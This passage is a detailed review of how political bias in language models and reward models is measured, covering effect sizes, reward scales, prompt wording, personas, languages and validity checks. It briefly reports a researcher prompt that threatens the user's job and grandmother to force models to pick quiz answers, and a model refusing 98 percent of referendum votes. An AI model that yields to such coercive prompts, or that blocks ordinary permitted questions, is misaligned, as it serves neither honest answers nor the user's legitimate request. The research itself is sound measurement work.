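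*Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the researchers suspected the opinions of the people who labelled the data had influenced the models. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because it doesn't compare models trained from the same starting point on different labels. UltraRM, which had the largest gap, learned partly from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rather than people rated the answers. The lean may also come from the base models, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests. Fulay and colleagues next trained reward models only on true and false statements, which removes the raters' preferences from the training data.

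The trend with size is weak evidence that larger reward models lean further left. The three models also differ in their base models, training data and training methods, as Fulay and colleagues acknowledge. Three models can be ordered by lean in only six ways, so a lean unrelated to size would still increase with size one time in six by chance.

### What the effect size ignores

The effect size that Fulay and colleagues report for each model, often called Cohen's *d*, is

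*d* = (mean left score − mean right score)/pooled standard deviation.

The pooled standard deviation measures how much the scores vary among statements on the same side. Some of this variation is unrelated to political lean. For example, a reward model may score all statements about clean energy high and all statements about abortion low. This increases the standard deviation and reduces *d*, even if the left-leaning statement scores higher on both topics. The researchers matched the statements by topic to remove such differences, but the calculation of *d* doesn't use the matching.

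Suppose the mean gap is 0.2 and the standard deviation on each side is 1, so *d* is 0.2, which researchers usually call a small effect. If the differences within pairs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, the left-leaning statement wins whenever a difference is above zero. Zero is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 standard deviations below the mean, so this happens in about 75 percent of pairs. The result depends on how closely the two scores in a pair are correlated:

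| Correlation within pairs | Standard deviation of the differences | *d* | Pairs in which the left-leaning statement wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.955 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 75% |

The left-leaning statement can even score lower in most of the pairs. If it scores 1.1 points higher in 40 percent of them and 0.4 points lower in the other 60 percent, the mean gap is still 0.44 − 0.24 = 0.2. Such a reward model would lean strongly left on some topics and mildly right on most, but its *d* would be the same as in the table. The share of pairs in which each side scores higher and the distribution of the differences would together distinguish these cases.

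### Reward models have different scales

Reward models don't share a unit, and dividing by the standard deviation does solve that problem. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 always means a 62 percent chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, but only because the formula fixes a scale parameter at 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the formula is a special case of a more general model in which that parameter can vary. If developers train with a different scale or a different kind of loss, the same preference can produce a much larger or smaller gap. Training can also widen the gaps, because once a model ranks all its training pairs correctly, doubling every score lowers the loss without changing any ranking.

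Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, show how large these differences can be. They gave five reward models pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun, such as whether a technician told a customer that "he" or "she" could pay with cash. The table gives the average size of the gap per occupation in each model's own units, and the share of pairs in which the female version scored higher, calculated from their log-odds:

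| Reward model | Average size of gap | Female version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 26.975 | 65% |
| Skywork-8B | 1.253 | 27% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 0.293 | 47% |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.072 | 60% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.002 | 51% |

If bias were measured by raw score gaps, Eurus would be more than 10,000 times as biased as ArmoRM. Skywork's average gap is about a twentieth of Eurus's, but it is more one-sided, favouring the male version in 73 percent of pairs. InternLM2 is almost as one-sided as Eurus, though its gaps are hundreds of times smaller.

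Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore compare models by the log-odds that one type of statement outscores the other in a pair, which rescaling the scores does not change. A model that preferred the left-leaning statement in 75 percent of TwinViews pairs would have log-odds of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.1. This measure treats a narrow win the same as a wide one, and it can hide preferences that cancel out, as with the moderate averages that Aldahoul and colleagues found. On a test of stereotypes, Skywork's overall log-odds were close to neutral (−0.037), even though it preferred stereotypical sentences about gender (−0.560) and anti-stereotypical ones about religion (+0.416).

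The size of the gap still matters for the finished chatbot. In a common form of post-training, the language model is trained to maximise its average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring of two answers to the same prompt by e^(gap/β). If a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer start out equally likely and the left-leaning one scores 0.2 higher, a β of 0.1 makes the odds 7.4 to 1, which gives the left-leaning answer 88 percent of the probability the two share. With a β of 1, it gets only 55 percent. Readers can therefore infer little about the chatbot from a raw gap without also knowing β, which developers choose to suit the scale of their reward model.

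### Comparing reward models with survey respondents

TwinViews shows which of two statements a reward model scores higher. Yang instead examined which Americans' opinions reward models resemble, and found that the models were closest to people from the South with less formal education. This result looks quite different from the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found.

Yang tested seven publicly available reward models, including UltraRM, on 493 OpinionQA questions with ordered answers. Each text that the models scored contained a question, the list of options and one option as the answer. Yang then converted the scores for the options into a distribution with the softmax function:

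P(option *i*) = e^(*rᵢ*)/Σⱼ e^(*rⱼ*)

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Yang compared the distribution with those of 60 demographic groups, using the same Wasserstein measure of alignment as Santurkar and colleagues, and ranked the groups by alignment for each model. People with incomes below $30,000 ranked well, as did people who identified with neither major party and chose "Other". People with more extreme political ideologies and some religious groups ranked worse.

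The seven models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement was high for income (0.91) and political party (0.83) but lower for education (0.42) and region (0.45), the two traits in the main result. OpinionQA defines each group by a single trait, so that result probably combines separate findings about Southerners and about people with less education.

### Why flat distributions can mislead

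The softmax function turns small differences between scores into a nearly even distribution and large ones into near-certainty. If a reward model gives four options scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21. If the scores are ten times as large, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The options rank in the same order in both cases, but the two distributions can resemble the answers of different groups of people.

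Suppose the options run from the most left-wing to the most right-wing, and three imaginary groups answer as follows:

| Group | Share choosing each option | Alignment with scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | Alignment with scores of 3, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Divided group | 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Conservatives | 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

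Both reward models score an option lower the further right it is, so both would look left-leaning on TwinViews. On Yang's measure, the model with small scores is closest to the divided group and the model with large scores is closest to liberals, even though the models differ only in the unit of their scores.

A reward model with a nearly flat distribution will therefore be closest to whichever groups disagree most among themselves. Yang's ranking fits this pattern, since people with extreme ideologies tend to answer alike and ranked badly, while people who chose "Other" as their party have less in common politically and ranked well. If most of the seven models had flat distributions, they would rank the groups similarly even without sharing any opinions, so their agreement adds little support to the result.

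Yang's other findings are consistent with differences in the scale of reward scores. Alignment varied more between models than between the groups Yang compared them with. On PRISM, a second dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 for the Beaver model to 0.93 for OpenAssistant's largest model. Adding a description of a person before each question, such as a statement that the speaker lives in the South, changed alignment only slightly. Small scores could explain this too, since they keep the distribution nearly flat even when the order of the options changes.

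This explanation remains a hypothesis, because Yang doesn't report how flat the distributions were. One check would be to rank the 60 groups by their alignment with a perfectly even distribution. If Southerners and less-educated people ranked highest again, the original result would reflect the spread of their answers rather than the reward models' opinions.

The two studies could also disagree for simpler reasons. UltraRM is the only reward model they both tested. TwinViews consists entirely of partisan disputes, while OpinionQA includes questions such as how likely robots are to take over the respondent's work. Southerners and people with less education include many Democrats, so a reward model can be close to these groups without leaning right. The format differed as well, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that adding a short instruction before each sentence changed 9 to 32 percent of reward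 models' choices on the pronoun test.

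## Whether the same test gives the same result twice

A person who takes the same political quiz two days in a row will probably get about the same result, but a language model may not, because its answers may depend on details that a person would ignore. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 12 studies they could find that had given the Political Compass Test to language models by February 2024. All 12 tested a version of GPT-3.5, and ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four options. Only three tested the robustness of their results in any way other than repeating the same prompts.

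Researchers have since measured how much changing each detail of a test shifts the score. Some changes shift it by a few tenths of a point and others by several points. A shift of half a point hardly matters for judging whether a model is left of centre, but it can easily reverse the order of two models.

### Repeated runs and the order of the options

Repeating an identical prompt usually changes the result little. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the PCT to five models in three languages, four times each at a temperature of 0.5. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.5 points in 27 of 30 cases and never above 0.9, on axes 20 points long. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature and two other settings that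 control how the software picks tokens. Only one of the three settings had a statistically significant effect on PCT scores, and only in one of the four small open models tested.

A low temperature can make a test look more reliable than it is. Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, each with 300 combinations of language, wording and format. As they lowered the temperature, the four largest models' answers became less random but more sensitive to the prompt, so the total variation stayed roughly the same. For example, at a temperature of 1, a model might agree with a statement 51% of the time under one wording and 49% under another. At a temperature of zero, it would always agree under the first wording and always disagree under the second.

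The order of the options can matter more. Debevc and colleagues calculate that if the options always came in the standard order, a model that picked the first one every time would score 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) found that adding verbal labels to the ends of an answer scale brought the models' political divisions closer to those of people, but the order still affected the results.

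### Rewording and negation

Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each Political Compass Test statement, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral 7B's economic and social coordinates were (−3.6, −5.2) with one version and (−6.0, −3.5) with another. GPT-3.5's moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Each shift is about three points, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements depending on the wording, and Mistral 7B did so on 14.

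Ten wordings make 45 pairs, and these examples are among the most extreme, so a typical rewording moved the scores less. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings. Kamal and colleagues used the same wordings on newer small models and found that wording strongly affected economic scores but affected social scores less consistently.

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, changed the statements themselves. They took 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries, translated them into English and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. Native speakers also wrote a version of each with an added "not" and another that reversed the meaning by changing a key word. Six students answered a sample of 50 statements in every version, to show how consistent people are. The table gives Cohen's κ between the answers to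 the original statements and the answers to each new version:

| Respondent | Paraphrase | Added "not" | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

A perfectly consistent respondent would score 1 in the first column and −1 in the other two. If a respondent agrees with half of the statements in each version, Llama 2 70B's score of −0.36 means that adding "not" reversed 68 percent of its answers, compared with about 85 percent for the students and 50 percent for someone answering at random. Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students on paraphrases, but it often gave the same answer to a proposal and its negation. Such a model's score depends partly on whether the questionnaire's designers phrased each statement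 as a proposal or as its negation.

Chen and colleagues reworded the voting instruction in their Dutch and Norwegian tests and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely changed their votes. Smaller models sometimes did, though they still resembled the same parties overall. Larger models generally gave more consistent answers, but all of these models are now old.

Size doesn't guarantee stability, however. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, had seven open models take the PCT in many roles and measured how far each model's average position moved when they changed the prompt. Reordering the options moved Llama 3.1 70B by only 0.09 points, but a rewording moved it by 0.73. The same changes moved Mistral 7B by 1.23 and 1.57 points.

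### Forced choices and free answers

Röttger and colleagues also gave ten models the PCT's four options without telling them to pick one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, answered 75.8 percent of the items. The researchers read 100 of the invalid responses. In 95 of them the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, in 63 it gave arguments for both sides, and in only 6 it refused outright.

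Röttger and colleagues then tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. Both GPT-4 versions still gave almost no valid answers. The GPT-3.5 versions answered at least 80.6 percent of the items. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt included threats. The researchers argue that if a model takes sides only under pressure, the side it takes is poor evidence about the model.

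In their last experiment, they asked Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 to write freely about each statement, for example in a blog post, and to take a clear stance. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. About two thirds of the changes on economic statements were from left to right, and most of the changes on social statements were from authoritarian to libertarian.

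Every change was from agreement to disagreement, so the political direction of each change depends only on how the statement is worded. The models may have been more likely to agree when choosing from a list, or more likely to disagree when writing an essay. Either tendency could produce the apparent shift without any change in the models' politics.

Debevc and colleagues found the opposite economic shift in newer models. Qwen 3 models scored on average 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian when they reasoned at length before choosing than when they chose immediately. These figures are rough because only 12 prompts per model were comparable.

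### Assigned roles

The largest shifts occur when the prompt gives the model a role. Bernardelle and colleagues prompted models with 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Most answers stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant, but Qwen 2.5 7B's answers covered 14 percent of the chart and Llama 3.1 70B's covered 49 percent. Adding the label "right-authoritarian" to the descriptions moved Llama 3.1 70B's average position by 4.7 points to the right and 7.2 points towards authority.

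The label "left-libertarian" had smaller effects in most cases, since the models were already in that quadrant. It moved three of the four smaller models to the right on economics. The word "libertarian" may have shifted their answers toward free markets, which many Americans associate with it.

A model that changes its answers when told to play someone else is following its instructions, so these shifts don't show that the test is faulty. But they are a problem for measurement if a chatbot adapts to details about the user that the researcher has overlooked. Models answered further left when playing people interested in history and further right when playing people in business, even when the personas had no political labels.

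By contrast, when Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, it mostly gave milder versions of the same answers. The share of "strongly" answers fell from about 60 to about 25 percent. The share of left-leaning answers on economics fell only from 71 to 64 percent, and the share of libertarian answers on social issues went from 70 to 71 percent.

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) tried to change models' answers to 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. System prompts telling models to take a left-wing or right-wing position changed few answers in most models, but clearly shifted those of GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Showing models a few sample answers to political questions had more effect, especially on economics, and the effect grew with the number of samples.

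The researchers then reversed the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, and most models shifted in the wrong direction. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included similar tests. The samples may also have changed how readily the models answered "yes" to any question. In a final experiment with questions phrased both ways, the two GPT-5 models adapted in all six languages tested, while Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English. Bernardelle and colleagues had moved the same Llama model by 5.2 and 6.9 points with the label "right-authoritarian", so a model that hardly responds to one way of steering may still respond strongly to another.

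### The language of the question

Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the official English, Spanish and French versions of the PCT. The table gives the economic and social coordinates:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7, −3.9 | −3.5, −3.2 | −0.9, 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7, −5.3 | −5.7, −6.7 | −6.6, −7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7, −6.1 | −5.8, −6.7 | −7.4, −6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.3, −6.0 | −6.3, −6.4 | −6.0, −6.7 |
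| Mistral Large | −4.9, −5.3 | −6.6, −6.6 | −6.2, −7.4 |

Every model scored on the economic left in every language, and only GPT-3.5 in French scored outside the libertarian half. The order of the models was much less stable. Five models make ten pairs, and switching from English to Spanish or French reversed four or five of them, depending on the axis. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on five pairs on average, so the English ranking barely predicted the Spanish or French ones. This is partly because the English scores were close together, with an average distance of only 0.58 points between two models on the economic axis.

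The official translations may differ in meaning, so the researchers also machine-translated the English test. Of the 13 shifts between languages that had not depended on a few particular items, 12 kept their direction and still did not depend on a few items. The researchers also reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back. Most of the French results survived, but GPT-3.5's shift of 2.1 points to the right in Spanish disappeared. Rewording the English test alone moved four models' economic scores by between 0.9 and 2.5 points, as much as many of the differences between languages.

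Other studies differ on the size of the effect. Debevc and colleagues found typical shifts of 0.5 to 0.8 points across 14 languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite work by Weeber, Ceron and Padó, who found very few significant differences between five Western European languages. Weeber and colleagues tested only the six of 15 models that passed a robustness check, which may have removed the models most sensitive to language.

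The topic may also affect how much a model's stance changes with the language of the prompt. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, including Kashmir and the dispute between Greece and Turkey over islands in the Aegean. Changing the prompt's language was the most effective of the methods it compared for shifting a model's stance. Texts in the languages of the two sides probably describe such disputes very differently, whereas arguments about taxes are more alike across languages.

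### New versions of a model

The same table shows how a change of version can be confused with a change of language. In English, the economic scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are almost identical. In French, the newest model scores 6.6 points further left than the oldest. Whether a researcher concludes that OpenAI's models have moved left on economics therefore depends on the language of the test.

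Even a little extra training can change a score. Kamal and colleagues took four models and trained separate copies of each on eight datasets, four with political content and four without. They then ran the PCT 2,693 times on the original and retrained models. Retraining significantly changed the scores in most cases, about as often with the non-political datasets as with the political ones. The results were similar on another quiz, 8 Values.

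This makes it harder to interpret the score as a political position, since learning to summarise scientific papers shouldn't change a model's view of taxation. But the study mainly reports whether changes were statistically significant, and with so many tests even a small change can be significant. Four datasets of each kind are also too few to show that political content makes no difference.

### Noise around a tendency, or no tendency at all

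These results could mean that language models have no stable ideology to measure, and that the prompt determines which of many political perspectives a model writes from. They could also mean that a model has a stable tendency and each prompt gives a noisy sample of it, as a single survey question does for a voter.

The evidence suggests that larger models have a political tendency, though only on some topics. Debevc and colleagues measured how often answers fell on the left or libertarian side of the scale, which random answers would do half the time. Across all combinations of wording, format and language, the smallest Gemma model's answers did so 50 percent of the time and the largest model's about 70 percent. No single prompt can explain the larger model's result, but about three in ten of its answers fell on the other side.

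Ceron and colleagues kept a political statement in their analysis only if the model gave a clear majority answer in 30 repetitions and stayed consistent when they paraphrased the statement, negated it, reversed its meaning or swapped the order of the answer labels. The larger models reliably supported environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order, which is usually a right-wing position. They had no clear stance on migration. Because this method discards statements that a model answers inconsistently, it makes the model's politics look more consistent than they are.

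Röttger and colleagues found that models gave the same answer to some statements under every prompt, while their answers to others varied as if drawn from a range of opinions. Converse explained unstable survey answers similarly, proposing that some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. In a language model, the division seems to be between topics rather than people.

Averaging over many wordings helps to estimate such a tendency. Suppose rewording shifts scores with a standard deviation of one point, and two models are really half a point apart. A researcher who tests each model with one randomly chosen wording will rank them in the wrong order about 36 percent of the time. With 50 independent wordings for each model, this falls below 1 percent. Many models score five or six points from the centre, so a single prompt is often enough to show that a model is left of centre,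 but ranking models takes many prompts.

Averaging scores across prompts can't remove an error that all the prompts share. Reversing the order of the options cancels a model's tendency to choose the first one, but a tendency to agree remains unless the test also includes negated statements. More consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate. When Debevc and colleagues let Qwen 3 models reason before answering, the scores varied much less between prompts but also moved 0.33 points to the left on average.

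The average also depends on which prompts the researcher includes. An equal mixture of English and French prompts would give GPT-3.5 an economic score of −3.3, which doesn't match its answers in either language. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend testing models the way people are likely to use them and limiting conclusions to that setting. For a French writing assistant, this would mean averaging over many realistic writing requests in French.

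## Whether the scores measure ideology

Averaging over many prompts can make a model's score stable, but a stable score may still measure something other than ideology. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) defines a measurement as valid if its scores meaningfully capture the ideas in the concept, and separates questions about measurement from disputes about the concept itself. Whether a quiz captures a lasting pattern of political positions is a question about measurement. No questionnaire can settle whether a program without beliefs can have an ideology, because that is a dispute about the concept.

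No single statistic establishes construct validity, so researchers gather several kinds of evidence. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) lists tests that computer scientists can use, and *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar list for measures taken from text. For political scores, the items should cover the concept, and the answers should relate to one another as the theory of ideology predicts. Different instruments for the same concept should agree, and a score should predict behaviour outside the questionnaire.

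A simple first check is to test a measure on models whose political position is undisputed. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, did this with LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, two models trained on partisan text. Both scored on the intended side on all four of Rozado's measures. The measures therefore respond to large political differences, but the differences between commercial chatbots are much smaller.

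### What the questions cover

Debevc and colleagues point out that the Political Compass Test has hardly changed since its launch. Some of its topics no longer divide left and right as they once did, and newer disputes are missing. Smartvote, the Swiss questionnaire, has 75 questions in 14 policy categories, all written for the 2023 election. But Barmettler had to drop eight questions about dividing up a budget because their format didn't suit the analysis, and left and right often differ most on fiscal questions.

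The choice of topics affects the score. Barmettler's models were significantly to the left of the Swiss parliament's average in nine of the remaining 13 categories, but not in security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media. A questionnaire with more questions on those four subjects would have made the same models look more centrist.

### Whether the answers fit together

Ideology in Converse's sense requires constraint between a respondent's answers, and comparing a model's score with a person's also requires measurement invariance. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds a more basic condition, construct equivalence, which requires a concept such as personality or values to mean the same thing for a program as for a person.

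To test invariance formally, a researcher would fit the ideal-point formula to people and models separately, then compare each question's discrimination and cut point. A question about gun control might separate left-wing voters from right-wing ones sharply but hardly separate models at all. The test needs many models with varied positions, which are hard to find. Barmettler's 66 models differed less on the main left-right dimension than politicians did within four of the six parties. Aldahoul and colleagues placed 41 models on a scale with 60,000 voters, so the voters almost entirely determined how the questions related to one another. Reading the models' positions from that scale assumes invariance without testing it.

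The assumption clearly fails in at least one case. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey to the base version of Mistral Nemo, which answered "support" to every question when that option came first and "oppose" to every question when the order was reversed. Unlike a voter's answers, these are evidence only of the order of the options, not of an opinion. Aldahoul and colleagues left the model out of the comparison. Outside politics, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites studies in which language models' answers to personality questionnaires didn't have the structure that people's answers have.

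The variance measure that Aldahoul and colleagues use for consistency reflects only a model's average answer, and their second measure has a similar weakness. It uses the precision with which the questions locate each respondent's ideal point. That precision is highest where many questions have their cut points, so the measure mostly reflects the respondent's position on the scale. A better test would measure how often the ideal-point formula correctly predicts a model's individual answers, and compare that with its success for voters.

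Debevc and colleagues found some evidence that models have learned which positions go together. They told eight models to answer the Political Compass Test as left-wing authoritarians. The smallest model answered at random. Among the other seven, 74 percent of the economic answers were left-wing, but only 48 percent of the social answers were authoritarian, slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance. The models hardly ever refused, so they seem to have associated economically left-wing views with socially liberal ones, as Americans often do.

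The test may also be at fault. For example, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. The test scores this answer as libertarian, but many authoritarian communists would have given it too. Debevc and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish this kind of mismatch from the effects of training data or safety training.

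### Whether different quizzes agree

Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass Test and academic survey questions ranked models similarly but not identically. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the test with two other online quizzes, 8Values and SapplyValues. The economic scores agreed closely, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.91. All three quizzes ask whether the respondent agrees with short statements, so some of the correlation could come from this shared format, for example if models tend to agree with any statement.

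The social scores agreed much less. The Political Compass Test's social axis correlated at only 0.03 with SapplyValues' measure of authority, but at 0.72 with its measure of cultural progressivism (the abstract gives 0.64). Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that, for language models, the social axis measures cultural values rather than attitudes to authority.

This conclusion may depend on only seven models. The study's main test covers 26 models, but the significance levels published with the correlations match a calculation from 70 sets of scores. A separate wording experiment produced that number by giving seven models ten versions of the prompt each. With seven independent models, a correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value between about −0.7 and 0.8. The economic correlation of 0.92 would still be clearly positive.

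In the same study, Sakhawat and colleagues found conflicting evidence when they compared the base and post-trained versions of two Llama 3 models. On SapplyValues, the post-trained versions were more culturally progressive, by 2.2 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger one. On the Political Compass Test, they were 3.3 and 1.6 points closer to the authoritarian end, respectively. If the test's social axis measured cultural progressivism, these scores should have moved toward the libertarian end.

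### Combining several kinds of measure

Quizzes with the same format can share the same faults, so it's more informative to compare different kinds of measure. Rozado combined four:

- how closely a model's text matches the vocabulary of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party
- whether its policy recommendations are left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning
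- how positively it writes about left-leaning and right-leaning public figures, 290 in all
- its average result on three political quizzes, each taken ten times.

Conversational models score left of centre on average on all four measures. The vocabulary measure also has some independent support. Across a million articles from 48 news outlets, it correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political bias by the organisation AllSides. But Rozado acknowledges that typically Democratic phrases, such as "domestic violence", may be more common in everyday language than typically Republican ones, such as "balanced budget", in which case ordinary prose would look slightly Democratic.

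Base models scored near the centre on the quizzes but slightly to the left on every other measure. Rozado suggests that base models often answer quiz questions incoherently, which pulls their scores towards the centre.

Rozado ranked the models by putting the four measures on a common scale and averaging them. Google's Gemma 1.1 2B and xAI's Grok ranked as the least left-leaning conversational models, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the most. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the measures, but these four aren't fully independent, because GPT-4o mini graded both the policy recommendations and the texts about public figures, and the vocabulary measure used the same two sets of texts. The measures' agreement on the direction of the lean is therefore stronger evidence than the ranking. Rozado also warns that a different mixture of methods might rank the models differently.

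### Questionnaires and referendums

Barmettler's comparison of Smartvote with 48 Swiss referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 is the clearest case of two instruments giving different results. Barmettler gave nine leading models the summary of each referendum from the government's official booklet and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini refused 98 percent of the time in the main version of the test, so Barmettler compared the votes of the other eight models with the recommendations of six parties.

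On Smartvote, the models agreed most with the left and least with the right. The rank correlation between a party's left-to-right position and its agreement with a model averaged −0.77. On the referendums the average was +0.34, and most models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. From Smartvote to the referendums, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points and agreement with the centre-right FDP by 6. Part of the fall comes from the referendums having two answer options instead of four, but this wouldn't explain why agreement fell so much more for the left than for the centre-right.

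A model's position on Smartvote also didn't predict whether its referendum votes were closer to the left or the right. The correlation was −0.25, but with only eight models, the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models accept progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has concrete costs. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with them less, whatever its politics. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But the other six models voted yes about as often as no, so a general aversion to change can't explain their results.

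The models may have been predicting or remembering the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters on 47 of the 48 proposals. Barmettler argues that even perfect memory wouldn't explain the shift to the centre, because knowing a result doesn't determine which party's recommendation a vote will match. But if a model always votes for the winning side, its agreement with each party equals the share of referendums in which that party backed the winner, and centrist parties usually do well by that measure in Switzerland. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the public on referendums held after a model's release, but the two models reported in detail had only eight such votes each.

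A concrete proposal evidently isn't enough to make a model vote like a centrist. Chen and colleagues tested models on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions, which are also concrete, and the models voted most often with left-wing parties. Those models were older and the motions described no official costs, so the two studies may not conflict.

### Whether a score predicts other behaviour

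Contreras tested how well language models' descriptions of themselves predict what they do. Twenty-five models responded to 300 statements about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. Their answers formed five highly reliable scales. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five traits. The correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings averaged only 0.09. For caution, the trait people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. These traits aren't political, but the results show that a model's answers can be consistent and still be poor predictors of its behaviour.

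In politics, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence of a link between a model's score and its performance on other tasks. Feng and colleagues gave small language models extra training on left-wing or right-wing news and social media, which shifted their Political Compass scores, and then trained them to detect hate speech and misinformation. The left-leaning models were better at detecting hate speech against groups such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning models were better at detecting it against white people and men. Each group of models was also stricter about misinformation from the other side's media. The models are long obsolete, and although the experiment shows that partisan training text can change both a model's quiz score and how it classifies text, it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot's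 score predicts its mistakes.

Sakhawat and colleagues tested that more directly by having 26 models label the political slant of 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale. A model's economic score didn't predict its errors on right-leaning articles, but the estimate is uncertain enough that a five-point difference in economic score could still correspond to a difference of about a third of a category in average error. More culturally progressive models seemed to have a smaller gap between their errors on far-right and far-left articles, the opposite of what one might expect, but this result wasn't statistically significant.

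Debevc and colleagues instead used prompts to give models political roles. Roles that moved a model by several points on the Political Compass Test changed its estimated probability that a text was hate speech by at most about 0.13. Accuracy depended more on whom the text targeted than on the model's role. On average, models rated a hateful text as more likely to be hate speech than a harmless one 69 percent of the time when the target was LGBTQ+ people, but only 57 percent when it was women.

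Debevc and colleagues also asked the models whether 30 debate topics were phrased positively or negatively towards their subject. A left-wing role reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points, a right-wing role by about 11, and a centrist role by 3. The loss therefore seems to come from playing a strongly political role rather than from the role's direction. They haven't yet reported whether models' ordinary scores, without an assigned role, predict their performance on hate speech.

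### Everyday political questions

Aldahoul and colleagues looked for the same lean in ordinary conversations. They took 1,019 political questions that people had put to ChatGPT, gave them to five newer models, and had three other models label each answer as conservative, neutral or liberal. The table covers the 883 questions with valid labels from all three judges:

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
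|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT answers (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |

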